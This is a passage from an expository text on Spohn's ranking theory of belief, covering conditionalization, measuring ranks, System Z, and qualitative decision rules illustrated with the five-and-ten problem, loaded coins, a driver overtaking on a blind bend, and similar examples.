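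The same rule also covers smaller changes. With x = 0, the agent gives up its view on A and adopts none in its place, which AGM calls contraction. If the agent believes A with firmness 5 and x = 2, it has met some evidence against A and still believes A, but less firmly. The rule does not determine x. *Ordinal Conditional Functions* treats x as something that experience causes in the agent and that cannot be judged rational or irrational. The theory covers only how the agent's other beliefs should adjust. Jeffrey had proposed a similar rule for probabilities, in which experience gives A a new probability short of 1 and the probabilities conditional on A do not change.

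Conditionalization is reversible because it only shifts two blocks of worlds relative to each other. After accepting with firmness 2 that it took the $10, the agent has ranks 2, 0 and 1. If it now accepts with firmness 3 that it took the $5, w5 goes to 0 and the other two worlds return to 3 and 4. To restore its original ranks, the agent needs to remember one number, its original firmness.

The rule also yields another full ranking function, so the agent can apply it again to any proposition of finite rank. As long as x is finite, both A and not-A still have finite ranks. If x were ∞, the agent could never give up its belief in A.

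Whether the order of two reports matters depends on the agent's starting point. Spohn proved that it doesn't if the agent at first disbelieves none of three combinations: both reports true, only the first true, only the second true. (He adds a condition on infinite grades that finite numbers always meet.) Take the person with no opinions who hears that the shop is shut and that the bus is late, and suppose she accepts the news about the shop with firmness 2 and the news about the bus with firmness 1. Whichever she hears first, her ranks end up as follows:

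| Shop shut | Bus late | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 2 |
| no | no | 3 |

If she later learns that one of the two reports was wrong, she keeps the one she accepted more firmly, whereas under lexicographic revision she kept the one she had heard last.

Where Spohn's condition fails, order can matter. If she hears twice that the shop is shut, once from a source that leaves her with firmness 2 and once from one that leaves her with firmness 1, her final firmness is whatever the last source left, because x stands for the firmness she ends up with. Rienstra (2017), in *RankPL*, which presents a programming language that computes with ranks, also describes a rule in which x stands for the strength of the evidence. One way to apply it is to add x to the rank of every world where the report is false, then lower all the ranks equally until the lowest is 0.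 Two reports of strengths 2 and 1 now leave her with firmness 3 in either order, and a contrary report of equal strength cancels any earlier one. Weak evidence may also fail to convince, since an agent that disbelieves something at rank 3 and gets evidence of strength 2 for it still disbelieves it at rank 1. Spohn, in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, distinguishes result-oriented from evidence-oriented versions of conditionalization and notes that probability theory has both.

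### Growing surer of the choice

An agent that reasons well about its options tends to become surer of what it will do. Under the ratio formula this was a problem, because once the agent was certain of one act, the values of the others were undefined. With ranks, becoming surer of one act doesn't change what the agent expects of the others.

Let A be an act of finite rank. Suppose the agent's opinion about whether it will perform A changes, so that every world in A moves by the same finite number c, up or down. Call the new ranking function κ′. Then for every proposition B,

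κ′(B|A) = κ(B|A).

The proof takes a few lines. If A and B are true together in no world, both conditional ranks are ∞. Otherwise the rank of "A and B" is the lowest rank among the worlds they share. All of these lie in A, so each has moved by c, and the lowest has moved by c as well:

κ′(A and B) = κ(A and B) + c.

For the same reason κ′(A) = κ(A) + c. Subtracting the second equation from the first, c cancels:

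κ′(B|A) = (κ(A and B) + c) − (κ(A) + c) = κ(A and B) − κ(A) = κ(B|A).

Conditionalization moves every world in A by the same amount, whether x stands for the resulting firmness or the strength of the evidence, so the result applies to both rules. In five-and-ten, the agent can raise its firmness that it will take the $5 from 3 to 30. The two worlds where it takes the $10 then have ranks 30 and 31, so it still believes with firmness 1 that it gets $10, given that it takes the $10. If it instead comes to expect that it will take the $10, those worlds have ranks 0 and 1, and the firmness is again 1.

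This stops Pruss's agent from repeatedly losing and regaining an expectation about loading the coin, because an agent with ranks has the same opinion about loading it at every stage.

The result also holds for several alternatives. Suppose the agent could also open a sealed envelope, and it becomes surer that it will take the $5. All the worlds where it does something else, whether taking the $10 or opening the envelope, rise in rank by the same amount. By the argument above, what it expects of each act stays the same. The difference in rank between the two acts doesn't change either, so if opening the envelope was less surprising than taking the $10, it still is.

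Conditional probability has the same property as long as the probability of the condition stays above 0. If Jeffrey's rule lowers the probability of taking the $10 from 0.2 to 0.0001, P(gets $10 | takes $10) doesn't change, but it becomes undefined if the probability of taking the $10 reaches 0. With ranks, an agent can disbelieve an act more and more firmly while its rank stays finite, and the conditional rank stays defined because a finite rank can always be subtracted. The conditional rank is undefined only if the act has rank ∞, which means the agent has ruled it out.

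The result assumes that the agent has learned only about its choice. If a cashier says that the $10 note is a forgery, the agent may become surer that it will take the $5, but the ranks of the two $10 worlds change by different amounts, so its expectation about the note changes, as it should.

Changing an agent's confidence about which act it will take preserves its bad expectations about each act as well as its good ones. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Such an agent might assign rank 3 to "I go right, damaged" and rank 5 to "I go right, undamaged". Given that it goes right, it then believes with firmness 2 that it is damaged, and no change in its confidence about going left will alter this. If the agent should not choose by that belief, the problem is in the two ranks it assigned.

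### Ranks beside probabilities

We can translate most of the probability calculus into ranks by changing the operations. According to Rienstra, taking the minimum replaces adding, adding replaces multiplying, and subtracting replaces dividing.

| | Probability | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Not in doubt at all | 1 | 0 |
| Excluded | 0 | ∞ |
| A or B (A and B incompatible) | P(A) + P(B) | min{κ(A), κ(B)} |
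| A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) | κ(A) + κ(B given A) |
| B given A | P(A and B) / P(A) | κ(A and B) − κ(A) |
| A and B, if independent | P(A) × P(B) | κ(A) + κ(B) |

The values in the top row have different implications for not-A. If A has probability 1, not-A must have probability 0, but if A has rank 0, not-A can also have rank 0. An agent believes A when the rank of not-A is at least 1, so belief doesn't require that rank to be ∞. An agent with ranks can therefore believe outright that it will not take the $10 and still assign finite ranks to the worlds in which it does.

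Ranks correspond to probabilities closely enough that Spohn could transfer the main theorems about independence and conditional independence almost word for word, though two things don't carry over. He explained the likeness by treating ranks as orders of magnitude of infinitely small probabilities.

One difference is that many small probabilities can add up to a large one, whereas the rank of a disjunction is the lowest rank among its disjuncts. Take a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one of which is sure to win. If an agent disbelieved of each ticket that it will win, all thousand propositions would have rank 1 or more. "Some ticket wins" would then also have rank 1 or more, although the agent is sure that it is true. So the agent has to give rank 0 to the proposition that a ticket wins for at least one ticket and, since the tickets are alike, for all of them. If it supposes that it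 buys a ticket, it has no view on whether it wins, whereas an agent with probabilities would know that it has one chance in a thousand. The advantage is that the agent with ranks can never believe of each ticket that it will lose while believing that one will win. An agent that believes whatever has a probability above 99% would believe both.

The other is averaging. Spohn saw no meaningful theory of integration, the mathematics of weighted averages, within ranking theory. Expected utility is a weighted average, so choosing by ranks requires a different decision rule.

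### Measuring ranks by giving up beliefs

Nobody has measured the ranks 3 and 4 in the five-and-ten example. Spohn admits that he chooses the ranks in his own examples arbitrarily, though he tries to make them look plausible, and adds that he would have to do the same with subjective probabilities. A critic can reasonably ask what it means for a world to have rank 4 instead of 6 if the order of the worlds stays the same. Economists faced the same question about utility until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's preferences, if they obey certain axioms, fix her utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit.

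Hild and Spohn (2008) gave a comparable answer for ranks. Their data are the beliefs an agent would have after giving up several of its beliefs one after another. Giving up a belief, or contraction, means conditionalizing on it with x = 0. This lowers the ranks of all worlds that contradict the belief by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. They use contraction instead of revision because each step of revision would need a firmness that has yet to be measured.

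A single contraction reveals only the order of the worlds. If the agent gives up the belief that neither A nor B is true, it stops disbelieving whichever of the two it disbelieved less. Several contractions in a row also reveal the sizes of the gaps. Suppose the agent expects to take the $5, which has rank 0, and has two alternatives, the $10 note and a sealed envelope that should hold $20. Here are two possible states:

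| World | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the $10 note, which is genuine | 3 | 3 |
| It takes the $10 note, which is forged | 4 | 6 |
| It opens the envelope and finds $20 | 5 | 7 |
| It opens the envelope and finds nothing | 8 | 8 |

The order of the worlds is the same in both states, so an AGM revision gives the same result in either. Suppose the agent gives up, in this order, the beliefs that it won't take the $10 note, that it won't open the envelope, and that it won't end up with nothing. In state 1, the first step lowers the note worlds to 0 and 1, and the second lowers the envelope worlds to 0 and 3. The third step lowers the two worlds where it ends up with nothing from 1 and 3 to 0 and 2. The agent now thinks that it may have a forged note, but it still disbelieves that it has an empty envelope. In state 2, the same steps leave the forged note at 2 and the empty envelope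 at 0, so its beliefs are the other way round. The final beliefs therefore show which of the two expectations was firmer, although the steps specify only which beliefs to give up and no ranks.

Spohn shows that the method works for any four incompatible propositions of finite rank and needs at most four contractions to compare two gaps. Enough such comparisons determine the ranks up to a choice of unit, much as comparing many pairs of intervals determines a scale of length. The result is a ratio scale, which has a natural zero but no natural unit, so multiplying all the ranks by the same positive number changes nothing. Ranks of 0, 3 and 4 describe the same state as 0, 6 and 8. We can therefore say that the agent is three times as firm in expecting to take the $5 as it is in thinking the $10 note good. We can equate one agent's firmness of 1 with another's only if something fixes a common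 unit.

The theorem requires a rich stock of propositions. Every finite rank must have at least six mutually incompatible ones, any gap between ranks must be reproducible elsewhere on the scale, and no gap may be infinitely large compared with another. A handful of worlds about banknotes meets none of the richness requirements, so the theorem doesn't guarantee unique numbers for small examples.

The agent's contractions must also obey six laws. One amounts to the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. Another, path independence, applies when an agent disbelieves two incompatible propositions. Giving up the two disbeliefs in turn must leave the agent in the same state as first giving up its disbelief in "one or the other" and then giving up whichever single disbelief is left. In five-and-ten, both routes bring w10 and w0 to 0. Spohn finds the laws convincing but concedes that ranking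 theory has shaped his intuitions about them. Few people can readily say what they would believe after giving up three beliefs in succession, so the theorem is better evidence that ranks have a meaning than that a person's ranks are easy to discover.

### Building ranks from rules

Judea Pearl's System Z, from 1990, produces ranks in two stages from a list of rules of the form "if A, then normally B". It suits an agent that starts with general knowledge and no numbers. A world obeys such a rule if A and B are both true in it, and breaks the rule if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the rule does not apply to that world, although the material conditional would be true there.

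1. Sort the rules into levels. A rule goes into level 0 if some world obeys it without breaking any rule on the list. Remove the level 0 rules and repeat the test with those that remain to find level 1, and so on. If at some stage no rule passes, the list is inconsistent.
2. Rank the worlds. A world that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other world has a rank one higher than the level of the highest rule it breaks.

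Five-and-ten needs two rules: "I take the $5", which has no condition and so applies everywhere, and "if I take the $10, I get $10". In w5 the first rule holds and the second doesn't apply, so "I take the $5" belongs to level 0. The rule about the $10 fails the test for level 0 because the only world where I take the $10 and get $10 is w10, which violates "I take the $5". Once "I take the $5" is removed from the list, w10 satisfies the remaining rule, so the rule about the $10 belongs to level 1.

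| World | "I take the $5" (level 0) | "If I take the $10, I get $10" (level 1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w5 | obeys | outside | 0 |
| w10 | breaks | obeys | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| w0 | breaks | breaks | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The agent believes with firmness 1 that it takes the $5. Given that it takes the $10, getting nothing has rank 2 − 1 = 1, so on that condition the agent believes with firmness 1 that it gets $10. Taking the $10 has rank 1 here and had rank 3 in the earlier table, but by the invariance result this doesn't change what the agent expects to get from it.

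Beierle, Kern-Isberner and Södler (2011), in *A Constraint Logic Programming Approach for Computing Ordinal Conditional Functions*, use another method, in which every rule carries a penalty and the rank of a world is the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. The penalties must be large enough for the agent to accept every rule, so that obeying a rule always has a lower rank than breaking it. With penalty p for "I take the $5" and q for the rule about the $10, the ranks of w5, w10 and w0 are 0, p and p + q, and p and q need only be above 0. The smallest whole numbers give 0, 1 and 2 again, while p = 3 and q = 1 give 0, 3 and 4. Here p is how firmly the agent expects to take the $5, q is how firmly it expects $10 if it takes the $10, and the agent can change either without changing the other.

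The agent's expectation about taking the $10 comes from the rule about that act. If the list instead contained "if I take the $10, I get nothing", either method would yield the confused order N. If it contained both rules, no ranking function could accept them, since w10 would have to rank both below and above w0. If it contained only "I take the $5", w10 and w0 would tie, and the agent would have no expectation about what it would get by taking the $10.

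In System Z, supposing a different act can make the agent lose beliefs that have nothing to do with its choice. If we replace the rule about the $10 with the plain rule "the notes are genuine", both rules belong to level 0, since the agent can take the $5 while the notes are genuine. A world where it takes a genuine $10 note breaks one rule and has rank 1. A world where it takes a forged one breaks both rules but also has rank 1, because System Z ranks a world only by the highest level among the rules it breaks. So when the agent supposes that it takes the $10, it no longer believes the note is genuine. Writers on default reasoning call this the drowning problem. Penalties avoid it because each broken rule adds its own penalty, which gives the world with the forged note rank 2. With System Z, the agent needs a separate rule for each alternative, stating what it would bring.

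System Z settles some questions that penalties leave open. Beierle and colleagues give the rules "birds fly", "birds are animals" and "flying birds are animals" and find two equally small sets of penalties, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). With the first set, a flightless bird that is an animal has rank 1 and one that isn't has rank 2, so the agent believes that flightless birds are animals. With the second set, both have rank 1, so the agent has no belief about whether flightless birds are animals. The agent expects birds to fly, so the two sets disagree only about birds it doesn't expect. An agent that uses penalties to work out its own acts could face the same ambiguity about an act it believes it won't perform.

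## Choosing by ranks alone

An agent with ranks knows what it would expect if it took the $10, and how firmly. To choose, it has to combine those expectations with how much it wants each outcome. Expected utility does this by averaging, which ranks don't allow. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2017) recalls that he sensed this gap but was content to use ranking theory in the philosophy of science, especially to analyse causation.

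Several people have since proposed decision rules that need only the conditional rank of each outcome given the act and a grading of how good the outcomes are. Conditional ranks exist for every act of finite rank, so these rules assign a value even to an act that the agent firmly believes it won't perform. That leaves the question of whether the agent can choose well by that value.

### Coins, notes and a blind bend

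Nothing terrible can happen with Pruss's coins or the two notes, so a third case is useful. A driver on her way to a ferry is stuck behind a lorry. If she overtakes on a blind bend, she expects to catch the ferry, and a head-on collision would surprise her to degree 2. If she stays behind, she will have to take the next ferry. She is careful and believes with firmness 6 that she will stay behind. Overtaking therefore has rank 6, overtaking and colliding has rank 8, and the conditional rank of a collision given overtaking is 8 − 6 = 2.

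| Choice | Act | Outcomes, with their ranks given the act |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leave the coin fair | $5 (0), $1 (0) |
| | Load it 3/4 towards tails | $5 (0), $1 (0) |
| Notes | Take the $5 | $5 (0) |
| | Take the $10 | $10 (0), nothing (1) |
| Bend | Stay behind the lorry | next ferry (0) |
| | Overtake | this ferry (0), collision (2) |

The two coins have identical entries, because the agent disbelieves neither heads nor tails with either coin. Any rule that uses only these inputs must give both coins the same value. It must also give that value to a coin loaded 3/4 towards heads, though that coin is worth $4 and the other two are worth $3 and $2. Such a rule could value the coins differently only if their ranks differed, and for that the agent would have to disbelieve a result that has one chance in four.

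### Outcomes the agent does not disbelieve

The simplest rule considers only the outcomes whose conditional rank is 0. A cautious agent values an act by the worst of them:

V(A) = the lowest utility among the outcomes o with κ(o|A) = 0.

An adventurous agent would use the highest instead. Either way, the agent with the sensible ranks expects $10 from taking the $10 and $5 from taking the $5, so it takes the $10. With the confused order N from five-and-ten, it would expect $0 from taking the $10, so it would take the $5.

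This rule goes badly wrong on the bend. The only rank-0 outcome of overtaking is that the driver catches the ferry, so she overtakes. She would do so whether a collision had rank 1 or rank 100, and whether it would dent a bumper or kill her.

Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and colleagues proposed a more careful version in possibility theory, a close relative of ranking theory. In terms of ranks, each outcome counts for its utility or its degree of disbelief, whichever is larger, and the act is worth the smallest of these numbers. Suppose a collision has utility 0, catching the next ferry 3 and catching this one 4. If the driver disbelieves to degree 2 that overtaking would cause a collision, overtaking is worth 2, the smaller of 4 (for the ferry) and 2 (for the collision). Staying behind is worth 3, so she stays. If she disbelieved the collision to degree 4, overtaking would be worth 4 and she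 would overtake. The rule compares degrees of disbelief with utilities, so the two must share a scale.

Dubois and colleagues also have an optimistic rule, so the agent has to choose between it and the pessimistic one. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, ask how someone should classify herself as an optimist or a pessimist. They also object that the pessimistic theory has agents prefer precise information for its own sake. Under this theory, losing $1,000 for certain is no worse than a gamble that might just as easily win a million dollars as lose $1,000.

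### Orders of magnitude

Ranks behave much like orders of magnitude of probabilities, and utilities have orders of magnitude too. Giang and Shenoy (2013, first published in 2000) use this similarity to derive a decision rule in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*. They scale utilities so that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. A number's grade is how many zeros come between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit, so 0.5 has grade 0, 0.03 has grade 1 and 0.002 has grade 2. The number 0 has grade ∞. The grade of a probability serves as its rank.

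Expected utility is a sum of products. Multiplying two numbers roughly adds their grades, and a sum is roughly as large as its largest term, which is the term with the smallest grade. Hence:

grade of EU(A) = the smallest value, over all outcomes o, of κ(o|A) + grade of U(o).

An act with a smaller grade is better. For the notes, $10 has utility 1, $5 has utility 0.5 and nothing has utility 0, so their grades are 0, 0 and ∞. The grade of taking the $10 is the smaller of 0 + 0 and 1 + ∞, which is 0. Taking the $5 also has grade 0, so the agent is indifferent between the notes. This is because $5 and $10 are of the same order of magnitude.

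A base smaller than 10 would make the grades finer. But $5 is half of $10, so it drops to a lower grade only if the base is 2 or less. With such a base, each side of a fair coin would have a rank of at least 1, because its probability is 1/2. At least one side must have rank 0, so no base that gives a fair coin valid ranks can also put the gains from the two notes in different grades.

Spohn has a more general objection to reading ranks as orders of magnitude. The likeness is exact only if the base is infinitely far from 1, so that each further rank makes a proposition infinitely less probable. Believing something would then mean giving it a probability infinitely close to 1. Spohn says he would bet his life on something that probable, but not on most of what he believes.

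The driver does better with orders of magnitude if she applies them to losses. If she applied them to gains, the collision would have utility 0 and could never affect the minimum. Let the loss from a collision be 1, with grade 0, and the loss from waiting for the next ferry be on the order of a thousandth, with grade 3. Catching the ferry involves no loss, so its grade is ∞. The grade of overtaking is the smaller of 0 + ∞ (she catches the ferry) and 2 + 0 (she collides), which is 2. The grade of staying behind is 3. A smaller grade now means a larger loss, so she stays behind.

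With base 10, a collision of rank 2 has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Waiting for the next ferry is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth as bad as a collision. Whatever the exact figures in these ranges, staying also has the higher expected utility. So she can choose correctly without a precise probability for a collision, even though she has been sure all along that she won't overtake.

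Counting losses also distinguishes the two notes. Compared with getting $10, getting $5 is a loss of 0.5 and getting nothing is a loss of 1. Both losses have grade 0, so taking the $5 has grade 0. Taking the $10 has grade 1, the smaller of 0 + ∞ and 1 + 0, so the agent takes the $10. With the confused order N, getting nothing has rank 0 and both acts have grade 0, so the agent is indifferent, although it expects to get nothing if it takes the $10.

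### Pearl's two integers

*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl 2013, dating from 1993) treats gains and losses together. Pearl interprets statements of the form "you ought to do A if C" as meaning that, once C holds, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it.

He gives each outcome a whole number. A bearable outcome has 0, a very desirable one has +1 and a very undesirable one has −1, and more extreme outcomes have larger numbers. An outcome with the number +i has a utility of the order of 1/ε^i, where ε is a very small quantity, and a surprise of rank k reduces its weight by a factor of ε^k. The value of an act then depends on two integers:

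n⁺ = the largest value of i − κ(o|A) among outcomes with number +i, or 0 if none is positive

n⁻ = the largest value of i − κ(o|A) among outcomes with number −i, or 0 if none is positive.

The act has the value n⁺ − n⁻, unless n⁺ and n⁻ are equal and above 0, in which case Pearl calls it ambiguous. (He calculates the ranks that follow an act from a network of causes, which makes no difference in the cases here.)

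Suppose catching the ferry has value +1, catching the next one 0, and a collision −4. Staying behind then has value 0, and the value of overtaking depends on how surprising a collision would be.

| Rank of a collision, given that she overtakes | n⁺ | n⁻ | Value of overtaking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | −1 | stay behind |
| 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | ambiguous | depends on her attitude to risk |
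| 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | +1 | overtake |

In the ambiguous row, the agent could gain a lot or lose a lot, and can't tell from the numbers which possibility matters more. Pearl suggests treating such a case as very undesirable, since people often say "you ought to" to keep someone out of one. He adds that other attitudes are legitimate.

His example is whether to take an umbrella. Rain from a clear sky has rank 1, every other combination of weather and umbrella has rank 0, and being in the rain without an umbrella has the number −1. If it is cloudy, going without an umbrella has n⁻ = 1 − 0 = 1 and taking one has n⁻ = 0, so the agent ought to take an umbrella. If the sky is clear, going without has n⁻ = 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no obligation to take one.

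The subtraction n⁺ − n⁻ doesn't follow from Pearl's reading of the numbers. Suppose one act has n⁺ = 3 and n⁻ = 2, and another has n⁺ = 2 and n⁻ = 0. Pearl's formula gives them the values 1 and 2, so by that formula the agent should choose the second act. But if ε is 1/100 and the coefficients are all 1, the first act is worth 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000 and the second is worth 10,000. The larger of the two integers should override the smaller. The difference doesn't affect the driver's choices, or any case where outcomes have only the numbers −1, 0 and +1.

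Five-and-ten poses a harder problem. If both notes have the number 0, the agent is indifferent between them. If $10 has +1 and $5 has 0, it takes the $10, but it would also give up $5 for one ticket in a fair thousand-ticket lottery with a $10 prize. As the lottery example showed, an agent with ranks can't disbelieve that its ticket will win, so the ticket also has n⁺ = 1 − 0 = 1.

### Gambles with ranks

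Giang and Shenoy also approached the problem from the agent's preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for probabilities. They imagine gambles whose prizes have ranks instead of probabilities. A standard gamble has only two possible prizes, the best one and the worst one. Its pair (x, y) gives the rank of the best prize and the rank of the worst, and at least one of them must be 0. From best to worst, the standard gambles are

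(0, ∞), …, (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), …, (∞, 0).

At (0, 2) the agent believes with firmness 2 that it will get the best prize, at (0, 0) it has no view, and at (2, 0) it believes with firmness 2 that it will get the worst.

Giang and Shenoy assume six axioms:

1. The agent has a complete and transitive order of preference over the prizes.
2. A gamble whose prizes are further gambles is as good as a one-stage gamble with the same overall ranks. The agent finds these by adding ranks along each path to a prize and taking the smallest total.
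3. The agent may replace any part of a gamble with something it finds equally good.
4. Every prize is exactly as good as some standard gamble.
5. The preferences over all gambles are complete and transitive.
6. Among standard gambles, the agent prefers those in which it expects the best prize more firmly or the worst prize less firmly.

Together these imply that every gamble is as good as exactly one standard gamble. By axiom 4, the agent can replace each prize o with a pair U(o). By axioms 2 and 3, it can then reduce the result to one pair:

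U(A) = the smallest value, over all outcomes o, of κ(o|A) + U(o),

where the agent adds the rank to both numbers of the pair and takes the minimum of each number separately. Giang and Shenoy prove that no other assignment of pairs both represents the preferences and obeys this formula.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the utility of a prize is the probability p at which the prize is as good as a standard gamble that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The pair records the orders of magnitude of p and 1 − p, so this rule can take account of both gains and disasters, whereas the plain minimum had to be applied to one or the other.

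In five-and-ten, the best prize is $10 and the worst is nothing. Suppose the agent finds $5 as good as a gamble in which it disbelieves neither prize, so that U($5) = (0, 0). Taking the $10 has the pair (0, 1), because getting nothing would surprise the agent to degree 1. This pair is better than (0, 0), so the agent takes the $10. With the confused order N, taking the $10 has the pair (1, 0), so the agent takes the $5. With order T, in which the two results tie, the agent is indifferent. So the value of taking the $10 depends on what the agent expects to get by taking it.

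The driver's best prize is to catch the ferry and her worst is a collision. To find the pair for the next ferry, she asks how surprising a collision would have to be for overtaking to be exactly as good as waiting. If the answer is 3, waiting has the pair (0, 3). Overtaking has the pair (0, 2), so she stays behind. She would overtake only if its pair were at least (0, 4).

But the pairs are coarse. A fair coin toss for $10 or nothing has the pair (0, 0), and so does a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10. An agent that finds $5 as good as the coin toss must therefore find it as good as the ticket. Giang and Shenoy acknowledge that their scale cannot express some distinctions that probabilities can. In their example, a gamble between two neighbouring prizes can be worth as much as the better prize.

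The rule can also make an agent indifferent to a clear loss. Suppose Pruss's coin pays $4 on heads instead of $5, and still pays $1 on tails, and the agent values $4 at (0, 1). The original coin has the pair (0, 0). The new coin's first number is the smaller of 0 and ∞, and its second is the smaller of 1 and 0, so its pair is also (0, 0). The agent is therefore indifferent between the two coins, although the original pays more on heads and the same on tails.

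The agent could give the loaded coin different ranks after all, by treating one chance in four as surprising to degree 1. The coin loaded towards tails would then have the pair (1, 0), the fair coin (0, 0) and the coin loaded towards heads (0, 1), which is the right order. But an agent that did this consistently would face the difficulty from the lottery example again, with only four tickets. It could avoid this by letting the ranks depend on how it divides up the possibilities. Spohn finds that kind of dependence intolerable in Leitgeb's attempt to reconcile belief with probability.

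### An earthquake and a job offer

Giang and Shenoy apply their rule to someone who is building a house in an earthquake zone. Earthquakes have intensities from 0 (none) to 12 (total destruction). The best prize is no damage and the worst is complete destruction, and the homeowner assigns each intensity a pair. She believes with firmness 1 that an earthquake of intensity 4 will happen while she owns the house. Some of the figures are:

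| Intensity | Value | Rank | Value + rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 12 | (21, 0) | 7 | (28, 7) |

Across all intensities, the smallest first number is 1 and the smallest second number is 0, so her situation has the value (1, 0). This lies between the values for intensities 3 and 4, so Giang and Shenoy conclude that she should build a house that can withstand intensity 4. They present this as a sensible middle way, since preparing only for the worst case would mean building for intensity 12.

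The example also shows a weakness in this method. Suppose the homeowner did not disbelieve an earthquake of intensity 12 at all, so that its rank was 0 instead of 7. Its line in the table would become (21, 0), but the two minimums would still be 1 and 0, so she would value her situation the same. Once the second number is 0, only the first can change, and it measures how surprising the most hopeful outcome would be, so a greater risk of total destruction makes no difference to her valuation.

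For outcomes better than (0, 0) the reverse holds, and only the most worrying outcome counts. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, report the same split for the possibility-theory version of the rule. That version matches the optimistic rule of Dubois and colleagues when every outcome is in the bad half of the scale, and their pessimistic rule when every outcome is in the good half. So the agent no longer has to choose between optimism and pessimism, but its attitude changes as its prospects cross the middle of the scale. The driver came out well because all her prospects were in the good half, where disasters count.

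Spohn illustrates the rule with an academic who has a moderately satisfying permanent job, J. She receives an offer of an exciting post that becomes permanent after five years if she does well (T) and leaves her looking for work if she doesn't (N). Suppose she values J at (0, 0). She should then accept if she believes that she will succeed, and decline if she believes that she won't. Now her present employer offers her the chance of a promotion, which has the value (0, x). If she believes with firmness t that she will succeed in the new post and with firmness p that she will get the promotion, the two options have these values:

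new post: (0, t)

present employer: (0, the smaller of x and p)

She should accept the new post if t is larger than the smaller of x and p. With t = 2, x = 1 and p = 3, she accepts, because 2 is larger than 1. Being surer of the promotion wouldn't change this, since x caps the value of the present job at 1. If x were 3 instead, she would decline. Spohn finds these recommendations plausible, though he notes that standard decision theory would treat the case differently. He grants that the rule may give quite implausible advice in other examples, but says it may be hard to tell whether the fault is in the rule or in intuitions shaped by standard decision theory.

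### Borrowing an integral

The Choquet integral is a way of averaging that doesn't require probabilities. It starts from the lowest possible utility and adds each further step up in utility, weighted by how certain the agent is of getting at least that much. Fargier and colleagues describe a cautious version for possibility theory. An agent can use it after converting its ranks into numbers between 0 and 1, usually by turning a rank k into c^(−k), where c is a constant above 1. The agent's certainty of A is then 1 minus the converted rank of not-A.

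In five-and-ten, getting nothing has rank 1 given that the agent takes the $10. The agent's certainty of getting at least $10 is therefore 1 − 1/c, and the integral is 10 × (1 − 1/c) dollars. If c is 10, taking the $10 is worth $9, and the agent takes it. If c is 1.5, taking the $10 is worth about $3.33, and the agent prefers the $5.

The ranks don't determine c. By Hild and Spohn's measurement theorem, ranks of 0, 3 and 4 describe the same state as 0, 6 and 8. But with c = 1.5, doubling the ranks raises the value of taking the $10 to 10 × (1 − 1/2.25), or $5.56, and the agent changes its choice. The integral therefore needs a fixed unit for ranks, which ranking theory doesn't have. With either of Pruss's coins, the integral is $1, because the agent has no certainty at all of getting more.

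When a plan has several steps, most of the rules that Fargier and colleagues examined let an agent work backwards from the last decision, keeping the best option at each point, because improving one part of a plan never makes the whole plan worse. The Choquet integral lacks this property, and Fargier and colleagues proved that finding the best plan with it is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as plans grow.

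### Adding wishes to beliefs

Spohn came to his later work on decisions through deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In a note on the history of a 2020 paper, he recalls writing his master's thesis on the subject in 1973 and already wanting to extend that logic to the practical syllogism, which is reasoning from an aim and a belief about the means to a conclusion about what to do. At the time, he saw no way to combine norms with facts except quantitative decision theory.

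The 2020 paper combines them with ranks. One ranking function, ν, grades how strongly the norms or wishes in question oppose each world, regardless of how likely the world is. The other is the agent's ordinary ranking function κ. Their sum grades the worlds by what ought to be so in view of the facts:

φ(w) = ν(w) + κ(w), with all values lowered equally until the smallest is 0.

An agent believes A when κ(not-A) is above 0, and similarly, A ought to be so when φ(not-A) is above 0. Suppose a homeowner wants a dry house but would rather not pay for repairs. She believes the roof will leak unless she repairs it.

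| World | ν | κ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| She repairs the roof and the house stays dry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She repairs the roof and the house gets wet | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| She leaves the roof and the house stays dry | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| She leaves the roof and the house gets wet | 2 | 0 | 2 |

By her wishes alone, the best world is the one where she does nothing and stays dry. When she also takes account of her beliefs, the world with the smallest sum is the one where she repairs the roof, so she ought to repair it. If she learned that the roof was sound, the conclusion would change.

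When the worlds include choices about which the agent already has firm expectations, the sum needs a correction. In five-and-ten, let ν be 0 for getting $10, 1 for getting $5 and 2 for getting nothing. The ranks of these worlds were 3, 0 and 4, so the sums are 3, 1 and 6. By this sum, the agent ought to take the $5 merely because it expects to. If it expected to take the $10 instead, it ought to take the $10, even with the same ν. An agent can avoid this by using ranks conditional on each act. Taking the $10 then has 0 + 0 = 0 and taking the $5 has 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent takes the $10 whichever act it expected to take.

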